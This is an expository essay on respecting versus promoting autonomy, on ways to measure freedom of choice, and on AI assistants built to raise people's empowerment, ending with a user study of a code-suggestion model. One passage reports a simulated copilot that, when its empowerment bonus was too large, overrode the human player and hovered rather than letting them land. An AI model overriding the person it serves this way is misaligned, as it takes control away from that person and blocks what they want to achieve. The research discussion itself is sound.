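Darwall replies mainly to the sixth premise, that the idea of autonomy supplies no principle against pushing. He accepts that autonomy can benefit the person who has it and might also be a good outcome in itself. In either role, it would be something for everyone to bring about. But he thinks autonomy also involves a *demand* that people have the authority to make of one another as free and rational agents. The man on the bridge can say "Don't push me" to the person whose hands are on his back. His demand is about what that person does, not about reducing the amount of pushing in the world.

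In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) connects this distinction with two ways of acting for someone's sake. Someone who cares for another person wants what is good for them, and thinks it good from anybody's point of view that they get it. Someone who respects another person lets that person's values and decisions limit what he does to them, whether or not the results are good. In Darwall's example, a parent can treat a toddler's refusal to eat broccoli as mere evidence of how unpleasant the meal will be, but if a middle-aged daughter refuses it, her parents should regard the matter as settled. They might conclude that she would be better off eating it, even after allowing for how much she values running her own life. Darwall says they would almost certainly be mistaken, but that acting on that conclusion would fail to respect her even if they were right.

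On this account the helper's reason is *agent-relative*, which means one can't state it without referring to the agent who has it. Tom's reason is that *he* shouldn't override Ruth's decision. An *agent-neutral* reason would be to reduce the number of overridden decisions, whoever overrides them.

Darwall also suspects that economists and utilitarians came to treat preferences as the measure of what to promote more because they thought people are entitled to a kind of vote on what concerns them than because they had a new view of what makes people happy. If he is right, they turned people's claim to decide into a quantity for someone else to increase.

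Pettit set out a problem for this kind of reply in 2000. If Tom thinks it right to post Ruth's letter, he commits himself to having a reason to prefer that he post it. Moral judgments apply to anyone in the same circumstances, so he must also think it right for the two fathers to post their daughters' letters, and have a reason to prefer that they do. But he can get more letters posted by burning one. To refuse to burn it, he has to give priority to his own conduct, and it is hard to see what justifies that if his being Tom makes no moral difference.

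Pettit suggests that the non-consequentialist can avoid this problem by treating "right" as similar to "prudent". Tom can agree that it would be prudent for a stranger to save for retirement without having any reason himself to want the stranger to do so. Likewise, he could agree that it is right for the fathers to post the letters without that alone giving him a reason to want them posted. Pettit considers this a substantial drawback, but not necessarily a decisive one. Darwall's distinction may make it less serious. Tom can still want the daughters' letters posted because he cares about the daughters, and because their making their own decisions is a good outcome. Those reasons can lead him to argue with the fathers or warn the daughters, but they don't permit him to use Ruth.

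Pettit has also tried to accommodate respect within consequentialism. Hurley describes Pettit's larger project, in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, as an argument that attachment, virtue and respect pose no particular problem for the theory. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit counts the respect I give you by acting from a respectful attitude as one of the consequences of my act. Tom can then see respect for Ruth as valuable in itself and not just useful. But if respect is one more good to promote, he should still withhold it from Ruth when that would secure more of it elsewhere.

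Appealing to the separateness of persons means denying the third premise, that autonomy for five people is better than autonomy for one. This reply requires giving up more than the others do. If lives can't be added up at all, it is hard to say why you should steer a lifeboat towards five drowning people instead of one when you can't reach them all. Darwall's account avoids this problem because it permits adding lives up and only limits what one may do for the sake of the total.

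How strict the limit should be is a separate question. Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether side constraints hold even when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Showing that a constraint has weight does not show that nothing could outweigh it. If the man's demand loses its force when a million lives are at stake, someone has to say roughly at what point that happens.

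Chappell's argument works against anyone who thinks of autonomy purely as a good to be increased and still expects it to rule out pushing. Whether it works against Darwall depends on how one judges the case of Ruth's letter. Suppose Tom truthfully shows her that two other women kept their decisions because he took hers. If she still has a legitimate complaint against him, and would have one even if no bad precedent followed, then one way of valuing autonomy does supply a constraint. Calling that complaint a confusion about the word "autonomy" seems too convenient, since she had the same complaint when he overrode her for her own good.

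### Protecting the autonomy that people already have

Several writers have looked for a position between maximising autonomy and treating it as a strict limit. Ngo, for example, gives preserving agency priority over enhancing it. He also cares about agency for its own sake only in agents who already exist, which rules out promoting it by creating people who want only that grass be green. A reader objected that happiness could be promoted in the same way, by creating people whom green grass sends into ecstasy. That is a fair objection to singling out agency, but it doesn't make creating such people more attractive. Pettit, in his 2024 chapter, similarly thinks we should promote goods such as happiness out of concern for the people who do or will exist, not to increase the number of people who have them. Unlike Ngo's restriction, his covers future people.

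Whether giving priority to what people already have acts as a constraint depends on what counts as a loss. Suppose each of the six people in the footbridge case has one unit of autonomy to lose, and a loss counts six times as much as a gain. If the helper measures losses from the present, when all six are alive, pushing the man causes a weighted loss of 6 and not pushing causes a weighted loss of 30, so he should push. If he measures from what would happen without him, the five would die, so saving them is a gain of 5. The man's death is still a loss of 6, so the helper shouldn't push.

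So weighting losses can protect the man only if the helper takes his own inaction as the baseline. That brings back the distinction between doing and allowing, which Chappell said autonomy couldn't supply. Even then, the weighting no longer protects him when there are seven people on the track. Ngo also follows strong principles of cooperation, partly because he expects to deal with the same people again, and he observes that these are hard to express as a quantity to maximise. He says it doesn't seem especially desirable to maximise the amount of honesty in the universe.

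### Rights among the goals

In "Rights and Agency" (1982), Sen proposed including the fulfilment and violation of rights among the things that make a state of affairs better or worse, an approach he called a goal rights system. In his main example, a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper named Ali. Ali's friend Donna can find out where to warn him only by breaking into Charles's room. A utilitarian might have to count the pleasure of a large enough gang against Ali's injuries. A strict side constraint protects Charles's privacy and leaves Ali to be beaten. Sen thought Donna should break in, because violating Ali's right would be so much worse than violating Charles's.

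This is more plausible than either alternative, and it differs from Nozick's utilitarianism of rights because rights needn't be the only goal. It could still require pushing someone off the footbridge, at least if a murderer sent the trolley. Sen could avoid this because he let the value of a state of affairs depend on the position of the person judging it, so someone who would have to do the killing might have to regard the result as worse than a bystander would. If Tom must count his own violation three times, burning Ruth's letter outweighs saving two others by 3 to 2, so he shouldn't burn it.

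By this point, the difference between promoting and respecting autonomy is rather small. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit describes honouring a value as, in effect, promoting an agent-relative good, which is that one shows respect oneself. He doesn't count a theory that has agents promote such a good as consequentialist, though some philosophers do.

Promoting autonomy and respecting it can still require different acts, because a helper who promotes his own good conduct has a reason to plan ahead. Suppose Tom knows that he will burn five letters next month unless the shame of burning one today cures him of the habit. If he is promoting his own good conduct, he should burn the one. Giving extra weight to his own violations doesn't change this, since all six would be his. A constraint forbids burning the letter only if it applies to Tom at each moment rather than to his record over a lifetime. Pettit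 mentions this stricter version but sets it aside.

### Why there should be more of it

Those who want to promote autonomy need to say why it is worth having more of. In "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987), Thomas Hurka answers that autonomy is a form of agency, which he understands as making an impact on the world and determining facts about it. If two people do the same thing, one after choosing it from ten options and the other because nothing else was available, both make it the case that this thing happens. The person with ten options also makes it the case that the other nine don't happen, and so is responsible for more.

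On Hurka's account, Clara the contented servant lacks responsibility for the shape of her own life, since her master has determined nearly all the facts about it. This account explains more than the suggestion that autonomy is good because it exercises our powers of reasoning. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* points out that people with no free choice, such as slaves, can exercise those powers too. Clara could think hard about where she would like to live, but she wouldn't be the one deciding.

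But the master determines many facts about her life as well as his own, so on this account he seems to have a correspondingly large amount of this good. To avoid this result, one could count only facts about a person's own life, but that requires a prior idea of which decisions belong to whom. The number of rejected options can't be all that matters, since Raz's point about variety applies here too.

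Even if Hurka is right, he has given a reason to promote autonomy, not to treat it as a limit. A good that comes in degrees can be outweighed by more of the same good, or by enough of something else. A helper convinced by him would hesitate before booking Lisbon for Ruth, but might still book it if she would otherwise have a miserable year.

### What a helper would be optimising

If autonomy is a good to promote, "optimise for autonomy" can be taken literally. The helper adds up how far everyone governs their own life and chooses the act with the highest expected total. Ruth's refusal counts in that total but can't decide the matter by itself. The helper can use Hurka's account to work out roughly what to add up. "Optimise for autonomy" is slightly misleading on Sen's account, because autonomy is one goal among several and the helper optimises the whole set. Ngo's helper has to know who already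 exists, what they already have, and what he will count as a loss.

For Darwall, and for Kantians generally, the instruction to promote autonomy can apply only to acts the helper has not already ruled out. Tom has to post Ruth's letter. He can then ask which of his remaining options would leave her best able to run her life, and perhaps offer to pay for Portuguese lessons in case she changes her mind. He needs some measure of autonomy to compare those options, but to decide about the letter he needs to know only that it was hers.

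## Measuring freedom of choice by the options available

Tom has posted Ruth's letter and can afford either Portuguese or driving lessons for her. With Portuguese she could still go to Lisbon next year or look for translation work, and with a driving licence she could take jobs in other towns. If he wants to give her more freedom of choice, he needs a way to compare the two option sets, meaning the alternatives she could choose from in each case.

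Economists have proposed many such rankings. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, reviews them and distinguishes the opportunity someone has from the process by which she chooses. His example is Jill, a new graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society may have already ruled out engineering for her, a village chieftain may have pressured her, or an official may have made the choice. In each case the process is flawed, even if she would have freely chosen the same job. Most of the rankings leave process aside. They assume that nobody interferes and, unlike measures of power, that she will certainly get whatever she picks. So they measure only the range of options, which is one part of what a helper who cares about autonomy might want to increase.

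### Counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) derive the simplest ranking from three axioms in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. A ≿ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means that it offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

- **No choice:** {x} ~ {y}. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because someone who can only go to Lisbon has no more choice than someone who can only go to Oslo.
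- **Some choice:** {x, y} ≻ {y}. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- **Independence:** if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change how they compare.

Pattanaik and Xu also assume that the ranking is transitive. Only one ranking then satisfies the axioms. It measures freedom of choice by |A|, the number of options in a set A, so A ≿ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|.

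A short proof for two pairs, {a, b} and {c, d}, shows how this happens. All four options are different.

1. By the no-choice axiom, {a} ~ {c}. Adding b to both sets gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}.
2. By the same axiom, {b} ~ {d}. Adding c to both sets gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}.
3. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}.

The proof doesn't use any facts about what the options are, and the same method works for larger sets of equal size. The some-choice axiom then places larger sets above smaller ones. For example, {a, b} ≻ {a}, so adding c to both gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}. Every other pair ranks equally with {a, c}, so {a, b, c} ranks above every pair.

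Foster finds that the counting result depends mostly on the no-choice axiom. If adding a second option can leave freedom unchanged but can't reduce it, only two rankings satisfy the axioms, counting and a trivial one on which all sets are equal. He also keeps only half of independence, so that adding an option to both sets can't upset their order but removing one might. This allows additional rankings, which still count options but only up to some limit.

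Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees 2004), they regarded the theorem as a kind of impossibility result, which gave them reason to reject or weaken an axiom. To see why, suppose Ruth can get to work only by train and her neighbour only by blue bus. The no-choice axiom implies that they have equal freedom. If the bus company then offers both of them a red bus as well, independence implies that they are still equally free, even though Ruth can now choose between a train and a bus while her neighbour can choose only the colour of his bus. (Pattanaik and Xu's own example has cars instead of buses.) A helper who maximised the number of options could therefore increase people's measured freedom by adding options that differ only in colour.

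### How different the options are

Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom, since the option of taking a red bus adds more freedom of choice for someone who can only take a train than for someone who can only take a blue bus. The obvious fix is to measure how different the options are. This would also fit Raz's view that an adequate range must include options of different kinds.

Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing sets of options by the range they span. If the options are political opinions on a line from left to right, the range is the distance between the two ends. Van Hees objects that people who may express only the two extremes would have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted this result. But van Hees adds that many Western countries allow every opinion except those on the extreme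 right, and by this measure their citizens would have less freedom of speech than people who could express only the two extremes.

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. The two buses then count as one option. However, this method treats similarity as all-or-nothing, so it rates a train and a bus as offering as much choice as a train and a glass of wine.

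Van Hees therefore tried using exact distances. The distance from an option to a set is its distance from the nearest option in the set. He replaced independence with a rule for adding the same new option to two sets, and both parts of the rule sound reasonable. If the sets offer equal freedom, the option adds more to the set it is further from. If the first set offers more freedom than the second, and the option is at least as far from the first as from the second, the first still offers more freedom after the addition.

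For example, holidays in Greece might last one, two, three or four weeks, with {1} denoting the set that contains only the one-week holiday. The no-choice axiom gives {1} ~ {4}. A three-week holiday is further from one week than from four, so adding it to both sets gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. A two-week holiday is one week from the nearest option in each of these new sets, so adding it to both gives {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

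Adding the same holidays in the opposite order gives a result that contradicts the previous one. Two weeks is further from four than from one, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}. Three weeks is one week from the nearest option in each of these sets, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

Measuring from the furthest option instead of the nearest leads to a similar contradiction. A helper who wants to measure diversity this way has to give up a plausible rule, and he also needs to know how different a bus is from a train. Carter (2004) suggests that some of the dispute about similarity comes from confusing freedom with freedom of choice. If the two differ, a second bus could make Ruth's neighbour a little freer, because there is one more thing he can do, without giving him a more meaningful choice.

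### Letting her preferences count

Sen objected that counting options ignores what people want. In Foster's version of Sen's example, one set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, while another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting treats the two sets as equal. If Ruth's preferences matter, the no-choice axiom must be rejected, because being able to go only to Lisbon would be better for her than being able to go only to Oslo.

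Economists usually account for preferences by ranking sets of options by the best option in each, an approach known as indirect utility. This puts the three good options above the three dreadful ones, but it also makes the three good options no better than the best of them alone. Jill would have as much freedom with engineering, her favourite career, as her only option as she would with dozens of careers to choose from. Clara, the contented servant, would lack no freedom as long as her master always gave her what she liked best. A helper who used this ranking would again be satisfying preferences rather than promoting autonomy.

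In 1991 Sen proposed a ranking that takes account of the other options as well as the best one. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if every option in B can be paired with a different option in A that the person likes at least as well. The three good options pass this test against the three dreadful ones, but the best good option alone fails it against all three good ones. However, the ranking can't compare many pairs of sets. Ruth prefers Lisbon to staying at home and home to Oslo, so it can't compare {Lisbon}, which has the better best option, with {home, Oslo}, which has more options. Foster calculates that with five options, about 15% of pairs of sets can't be compared.

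A helper might try to settle these cases by giving some weight to freedom and some to preferences. The economist Nicolas Gravel showed in *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* that, under fairly general conditions, a ranking that combines the two is transitive only if the person always prefers the set that offers more freedom. In that case, the helper could consider only the person's preferences. Gravel concluded that freedom can have only instrumental value in such a ranking.

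A simple rule illustrates the difficulty. Suppose Tom ranks one set above another if it has at least as many options and at least as good a best option, and does better on at least one of the two. If one set has more options but Ruth prefers the best option in the other, he calls them equal. Ruth likes Hull even less than Oslo. Tom therefore calls {Oslo, Hull} equal to {Lisbon}, because it has more options but a worse best one, and equal to {home} for the same reason. But he ranks {Lisbon} above {home}, because each has one option and Ruth prefers Lisbon, so his judgments of equality are not transitive. His judgments that one set is *better* than another are transitive, and Gravel showed that this is possible in general. But no scores could represent all his judgments, because sets he calls equal would need the same score.

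He could avoid the problem by using one of the two considerations only to break ties. If preferences came first, he would give up any number of good options for a slight improvement in the best one. If the number of options came first, he would rather leave Ruth with Oslo and Hull than with Lisbon alone. Both rules are transitive, but neither balances freedom against preferences.

### What a reasonable person might want

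A helper could consider all the preferences that a reasonable person might have, rather than Ruth's own, as Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982. An option then counts only if some reasonable person would choose it from the set. Lisbon and home both count, because reasonable people could prefer either, but a dismal option doesn't count next to a wonderful one. The helper doesn't need to know what Ruth wants, and her options keep their value even if he does know.

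Someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable, though, and that decision could disadvantage people with unusual values. It is unclear, for example, whether a lifelong vow of obedience would count as an option worth having. The approach can also produce circular rankings. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, study a rule that pools two sets of options, identifies which options a reasonable person might choose from the pool, and ranks the set that contributed more of them higher.

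Their counterexample is abstract, but it fits Ruth's situation. Her options could be one excellent course, three weaker courses and two jobs. No reasonable person would take a weaker course if the excellent one were available, but each weaker course has something to recommend it over the other two. Reasonable people also disagree about whether the jobs are better than the courses, and about which job is better. The three weaker courses therefore rank above the two jobs by 3 to 2, and the two jobs rank above the excellent course by 2 to 1. But the excellent course ranks above the three weaker courses by 1 to 0, because nobody would choose a weaker course when all four are available. A helper who followed this ranking could keep replacing one set with a higher-ranked one and end up back at the first set.

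Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, uses similar assumptions to argue that freedom of choice isn't valuable for its own sake at all. His example is an insurance policy. Reasonable people can disagree about whether to buy it or skip it, but everyone should prefer getting it free to doing either. He argues as follows:

1. {buy, skip} offers more valuable freedom of choice than {buy}, because reasonable people could choose either option.
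2. {buy, skip, free} offers freedom at least as valuable as {buy, skip}, because it includes both of those options.
3. {free} offers freedom as valuable as {buy, skip, free}, because no reasonable person would buy or skip the insurance when it's free.
4. {free} therefore offers more valuable freedom of choice than {buy}.
5. But neither set offers any choice, so this can't be true.

Gustafsson thinks the most plausible response to the argument is to deny that freedom of choice has any value of its own. Hurka would instead reject the third step, because on his account someone with three options is also responsible for turning two of them down. Gustafsson replies with the case of an employer who lets an employee keep her salary or swap it for any lower one. She now has many offers to refuse, but it is hard to believe that this is good for her in any way. This seems a fair objection to valuing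 choice by the number of options refused.

The second step is easier to doubt. When the person could only buy a policy or skip it, she had to decide how much security was worth to her. Once a free policy is available, she has nothing to think about. Jones and Sugden noticed that people may value options because the options can satisfy many reasonable preferences, or because choosing between them is significant. Adding the free policy reduces freedom of the second kind. A defender of autonomy can accept this, but it means that Tom makes Ruth's choices less significant whenever he offers her something obviously better. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns once we ask about the *overall* value of freedom of choice, which a helper would need in order to maximise that freedom.

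### Tea or coffee

Options can also be valuable because people don't yet know what they will want. Ruth is ordering breakfast for tomorrow, and she can order tea alone or both tea and coffee. She is equally likely to want either drink, and the one she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other nothing. If she orders only tea, her expected utility is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. If she orders both, she will have the drink she wants in either case, so her expected utility is 10, and the option of coffee is worth 5.

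If she becomes 90% sure she will want tea, {tea} is worth 9, and adding coffee increases the value by only 1. Once she is certain, {tea} and {tea, coffee} are both worth 10, so adding coffee is worth nothing.

The general formula is V(A) = Σ pₛ maxₐ uₛ(a), where the sum is over the tastes s that Ruth might have, pₛ is the probability of each taste, and maxₐ uₛ(a) is the utility of the best option in the set A given that taste. A helper who uses V to measure freedom values giving Ruth a choice only because he is uncertain which option will have the most utility for her. As he gets better at predicting her tastes, he can remove more of her options without lowering V, just as he could take over more of her decisions when his aim was to satisfy her preferences.

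*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) starts with a person's ranking of menus. The person considers a menu at least as good as any part of it, and may consider two menus together better than either alone. Kreps showed that if the ranking also meets a further consistency condition, we can describe the person as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

Kreps's theorem shows only that a person ranks menus as if she were uncertain about what she will want. Someone who simply enjoys having a choice could rank them the same way without any such doubt. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that a similar description fits any numerical scoring of menus on which extra options never make a menu worse, provided the person is also extremely pessimistic about her future tastes. Because the description fits so many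 people, it is weak evidence of their motives. The theorem therefore doesn't show that uncertainty is the only reason to value a choice, though a helper who maximises V acts as though it were.

In 1995 Kenneth Arrow proposed using this kind of expected utility as a measure of freedom. Foster shows that it can reproduce Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. This happens if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely to be the person's own and the utility of an option is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. Counting is therefore a sensible rule for a helper who has no idea what anyone wants, though helpers are rarely that uninformed.

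*Freedom counts* (2025), by João Ferreira and colleagues, surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, who compared sets of options available to other people. An overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom. A large majority also judged which sets offered more freedom using rules based on their size, although the exact rules they seemed to follow differed considerably. This gives counting options more support than its critics might expect, but people can use size as a rough guide without thinking that a nearly identical option, such as a second bus of a different colour, makes anyone freer.

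### Attempts to measure "autonomy freedom"

If Tom manipulates Ruth until Lisbon is the only place she could want to go, all her other options are still open, so counting her options shows no loss. Some economists have tried to address this by measuring what they call autonomy freedom, which depends on how people form their preferences as well as on what they can choose. Sebastiano Bavetta and Vitorocco Peragine, in *Measuring Autonomy Freedom* (2006), proposed, roughly, judging a person's options in relation to the preferences she could have formed by deliberating. If Tom's manipulation leaves Ruth able to form only one of those preferences, such a measure can show a loss even though her options haven't changed.

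That is an improvement, but applying the measure requires knowing which preferences Ruth *could* have formed, and the historical theories of autonomy had trouble with a similar question. The measure may also score people with settled convictions too low. The lawyer who entered a convent might be unable to imagine wanting anything else, even though she deliberated for years, more than most people ever do.

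Asking people directly is easier. Bavetta and Pietro Navarra, in *The Economics of Freedom* (2012), used a question from the World Values Survey about how much choice and control people feel they have over how their lives turn out. Foster also mentions Sabina Alkire's work on how much outside pressure motivates people's actions. Such surveys can provide some information about process that option counts leave out. But Clara might well report complete control over her life, because she has never wanted anything that her master refused.

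### Sugden's case for opportunity

Sugden has argued that we should stop trying to satisfy preferences, partly because people often don't have consistent ones. Ruth might choose Lisbon after reading a brochure and home after a phone call from her father, though neither place has changed. No single utility function represents both choices, and a helper who wants to satisfy her preferences has to decide which is really hers. Conly took similar evidence as a reason to restrict people's choices, but in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are coherent. On his view, it is good for Ruth to be able to get whatever she turns out to want, and she takes responsibility for what she chooses, even if she wanted something else the day before. He argued that competitive markets do well by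 this standard, since somebody usually has a reason to offer what others are willing to pay for.

This simplifies Tom's job in one way, because he no longer has to find the true preferences behind Ruth's changing choices, but it doesn't tell him how to compare Portuguese lessons with driving lessons. If one option set includes everything in another, plus more, it clearly offers at least as much opportunity. But each kind of lesson opens up options that the other doesn't, so Tom would still need a measure of opportunity to compare them.

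People sometimes want fewer opportunities. Ruth may ask Tom to hide her credit card until the end of the month, and she would be annoyed if he refused in order to keep her options open. Sugden could reply that being able to restrict one's own later choices is also an opportunity. That seems right when she makes the request, but it doesn't settle whether Tom should return the card if she changes her mind a week later. If what matters is that she can get what she wants at the time, he should return it, but then she never really had the opportunity to restrict her later choices.

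The more serious problem for anyone who cares about autonomy is that the criterion doesn't account for how people come to want things. A seller can profit by supplying what Ruth already wants or by getting her to want what he sells. Either way, she loses no opportunity as long as he doesn't remove any of her other options.

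## Measuring an agent's power to reach its goals

The rankings of option sets assumed that Ruth would get whatever she picked. But she may pick Lisbon and then miss a deadline, or the university may turn her down. AI researchers have developed measures that allow for this, based on how reliably a person's actions can bring about one outcome or another. They did so partly because they doubted the obvious alternative of finding out what the person wants and helping her get exactly that.

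### The trouble with someone else's utility function

A helper trying to maximise another person's utility has to express her wishes in his own concepts, which may not match hers. Suppose Tom is helping Ruth's grandmother, who wants her house free of evil spirits. He doesn't believe in spirits, so nothing in his picture of the world corresponds to what she wants gone. He could treat the wish as already satisfied or pay for a ceremony that makes her feel safe, but either way he is choosing an interpretation for her. A machine whose concepts are very different from people's could have the same difficulty with much more ordinary wishes.

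Many wishes also refer to the person who has them. For example, Ruth wants food in her own stomach. A helper who copied that wish would want food in his own stomach, so he has to turn it into a wish about Ruth's. This is easy with food but harder with her wish to live among beautiful things, because what she finds beautiful depends on details of her mind that a helper may not share or understand.

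Tom may not be able to tell what Ruth wants by watching what she does. If she goes to the library every evening, she may love books, or her flat may be cold, or she may like the librarian. Even more explanations are possible if Tom allows that people make mistakes, since someone who wants to save money but is bad at it can behave just like someone who doesn't care about saving. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number is consistent with anything Ruth does.

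Friends cope with all this fairly well, and they can guess roughly and apologise later. But a machine that maximises a function needs a precise one, and may do a lot of damage if the function is slightly wrong.

Heitzig and Potham contrast their design with assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In these games, the machine's uncertainty about the person's utility function is an advantage because it gives the machine a reason to keep learning. But in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out that people may not know their own goals and may act badly by their own standards. Myers and colleagues compare their preferred helper to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome.

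*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choice with a hallway where heavy objects block a person's way. A robot could carry her to the other end, or it could move the objects and let her walk. If it clears the hallway, it doesn't need to know where she is going.

### Control measured in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that doesn't mention goals at all. They called it empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into the later state of its surroundings. As Du and colleagues write it, in slightly different notation, the empowerment of an agent in state s is

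E(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Here A is what the agent does, S′ is the state of the world a fixed number of steps later, and H measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the agent did, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning it. The difference is the mutual information. The channel capacity is the largest mutual information the agent could achieve by changing the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. The term comes from communications engineering, and here the world is the channel that carries information from the agent's action to the later state.

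Suppose Ruth has four buttons, each of which reliably produces a different outcome. If she presses them equally often, the outcome has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning which button she pressed removes all the uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

If two of the buttons do the same thing, there are only three outcomes. If she still pressed all four buttons equally often, the outcomes would have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the mutual information would be 1.5 bits. She can raise it to its maximum, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits, by treating the duplicate buttons as one and making each outcome equally likely. This maximum is her empowerment.

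Unreliable buttons give her less control. If she has two buttons and each produces the other's outcome 10% of the time, her empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If every button produces a random outcome, her empowerment is zero, no matter how many buttons she has.

Empowerment therefore improves on counting options by discounting those that may not work and ignoring extra ones that lead to the same place. But *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) points out that if chance plays no part and the possible states can be listed, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. That number depends on how the helper describes the world. A red bus and a blue bus count as one option if the description leaves out the colour of buses, and as two if it includes it.

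### Assistants that try to increase it

Du and colleagues compared an assistant that tried to raise a person's empowerment with others that tried to guess her goal. In one simulation, four heavy blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks, and the person would then head for a goal that the assistant couldn't see. When the goal-guessing assistant considered only two goals, one of them correct, it succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person took 2.57 steps on average. Its success rate was 55% when the correct goal wasn't on its list and 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal.

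The assistant that guessed the person's goal failed when it pushed a block onto the square she wanted. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, though the person needed 4.8 steps on average. So a helper who knows what someone wants can help her faster, but one who guesses wrongly may do worse than one who doesn't guess.

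The same researchers then tested the idea with 20 human players of *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A computer copilot that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. Each participant played 50 rounds with a copilot rewarded for landing successfully and 50 with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. Computing true empowerment would have taken too long, so the bonus depended on how widely the craft's final positions varied in ten random simulations from its current state.

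Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, though some participants noticed that they had less control of the side thrusters. Participants lost some control over the craft's movements but gained control over where it ended up. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of survey questions.

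When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, perhaps because landing in one place would have ruled out all the others. A helper who maximised Ruth's open options would obstruct her wedding for the same reason. People usually want options so that they can eventually take one, and a copilot that never lets the pilot land prevents that.

Myers and colleagues measure what they call effective empowerment, the information a person's actions carry given how she actually behaves, which avoids calculating everything she *could* do. If Ruth has four reliable buttons but presses the first 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, her empowerment is still 2 bits, but her effective empowerment is only about 0.24 bits. Assistants trained to raise effective empowerment did better than earlier ones in a grid with obstacles, and the method also worked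 in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game.

Myers and colleagues also proved a result connecting effective empowerment with what people want. They describe a person's wants by a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number much as a utility function does. Their proof makes four assumptions:

- The person is approximately rational, so she is more likely to take an action the more reward it leads to.
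- Her reward function is equally likely to favour any of the possible states.
- She and the assistant can eventually reach every state.
- The assistant looks far enough into the future.

Under these assumptions, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of her expected reward. An assistant that increases effective empowerment therefore also raises a guaranteed minimum for that reward.

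However, the guarantee applies to the *average* over all the reward functions Ruth might have had, rather than to the one she has. An assistant could raise that average but leave her worse off by closing off Lisbon while opening up three cities she has never thought of. The second assumption is also unrealistic, because people care a lot about a few things and very little about most others.

Ji and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later confirmed that when there are finitely many states and no kind of reward is likelier than another, an agent in a highly empowered state can adapt well to whatever task it receives. But they also showed that if some rewards are likelier than others, a highly empowered state may not help it adapt at all. And if states vary continuously, an agent can have unlimited empowerment and gain almost nothing from it. For example, a dial with a million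 distinguishable settings would give Ruth nearly 20 bits of empowerment even if its full range changed the temperature of her room by only a thousandth of a degree, and she would never notice losing that control.

### A language model that leaves decisions to programmers

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start helpfully but then write a long passage based on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

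Their training method, called Empower, needs only a collection of finished programs. It cuts a program off at a random point, and a language model estimates how predictable the text after the cut is. Starting from the cut, the method finds the longest passage whose total probability is still above a chosen threshold, and trains the assistant to produce that passage and no more. The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about where the program is going, so the programmer loses little control when the assistant writes it, and that her choices make a difference in the unpredictable text that comes next.

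Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by another language model. They tested the assistants on 554 new problems, again using a language model in place of the human programmer. With the smallest assistant, Empower more than doubled the proportion of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative they tried.

In a double-blind study of Empower, 18 people worked on a problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

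| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestions per person** | about 208 | about 333 |
| **Average length of a suggestion** | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| **Suggestions accepted** | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| **Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion** | 9.56 | 12.91 |

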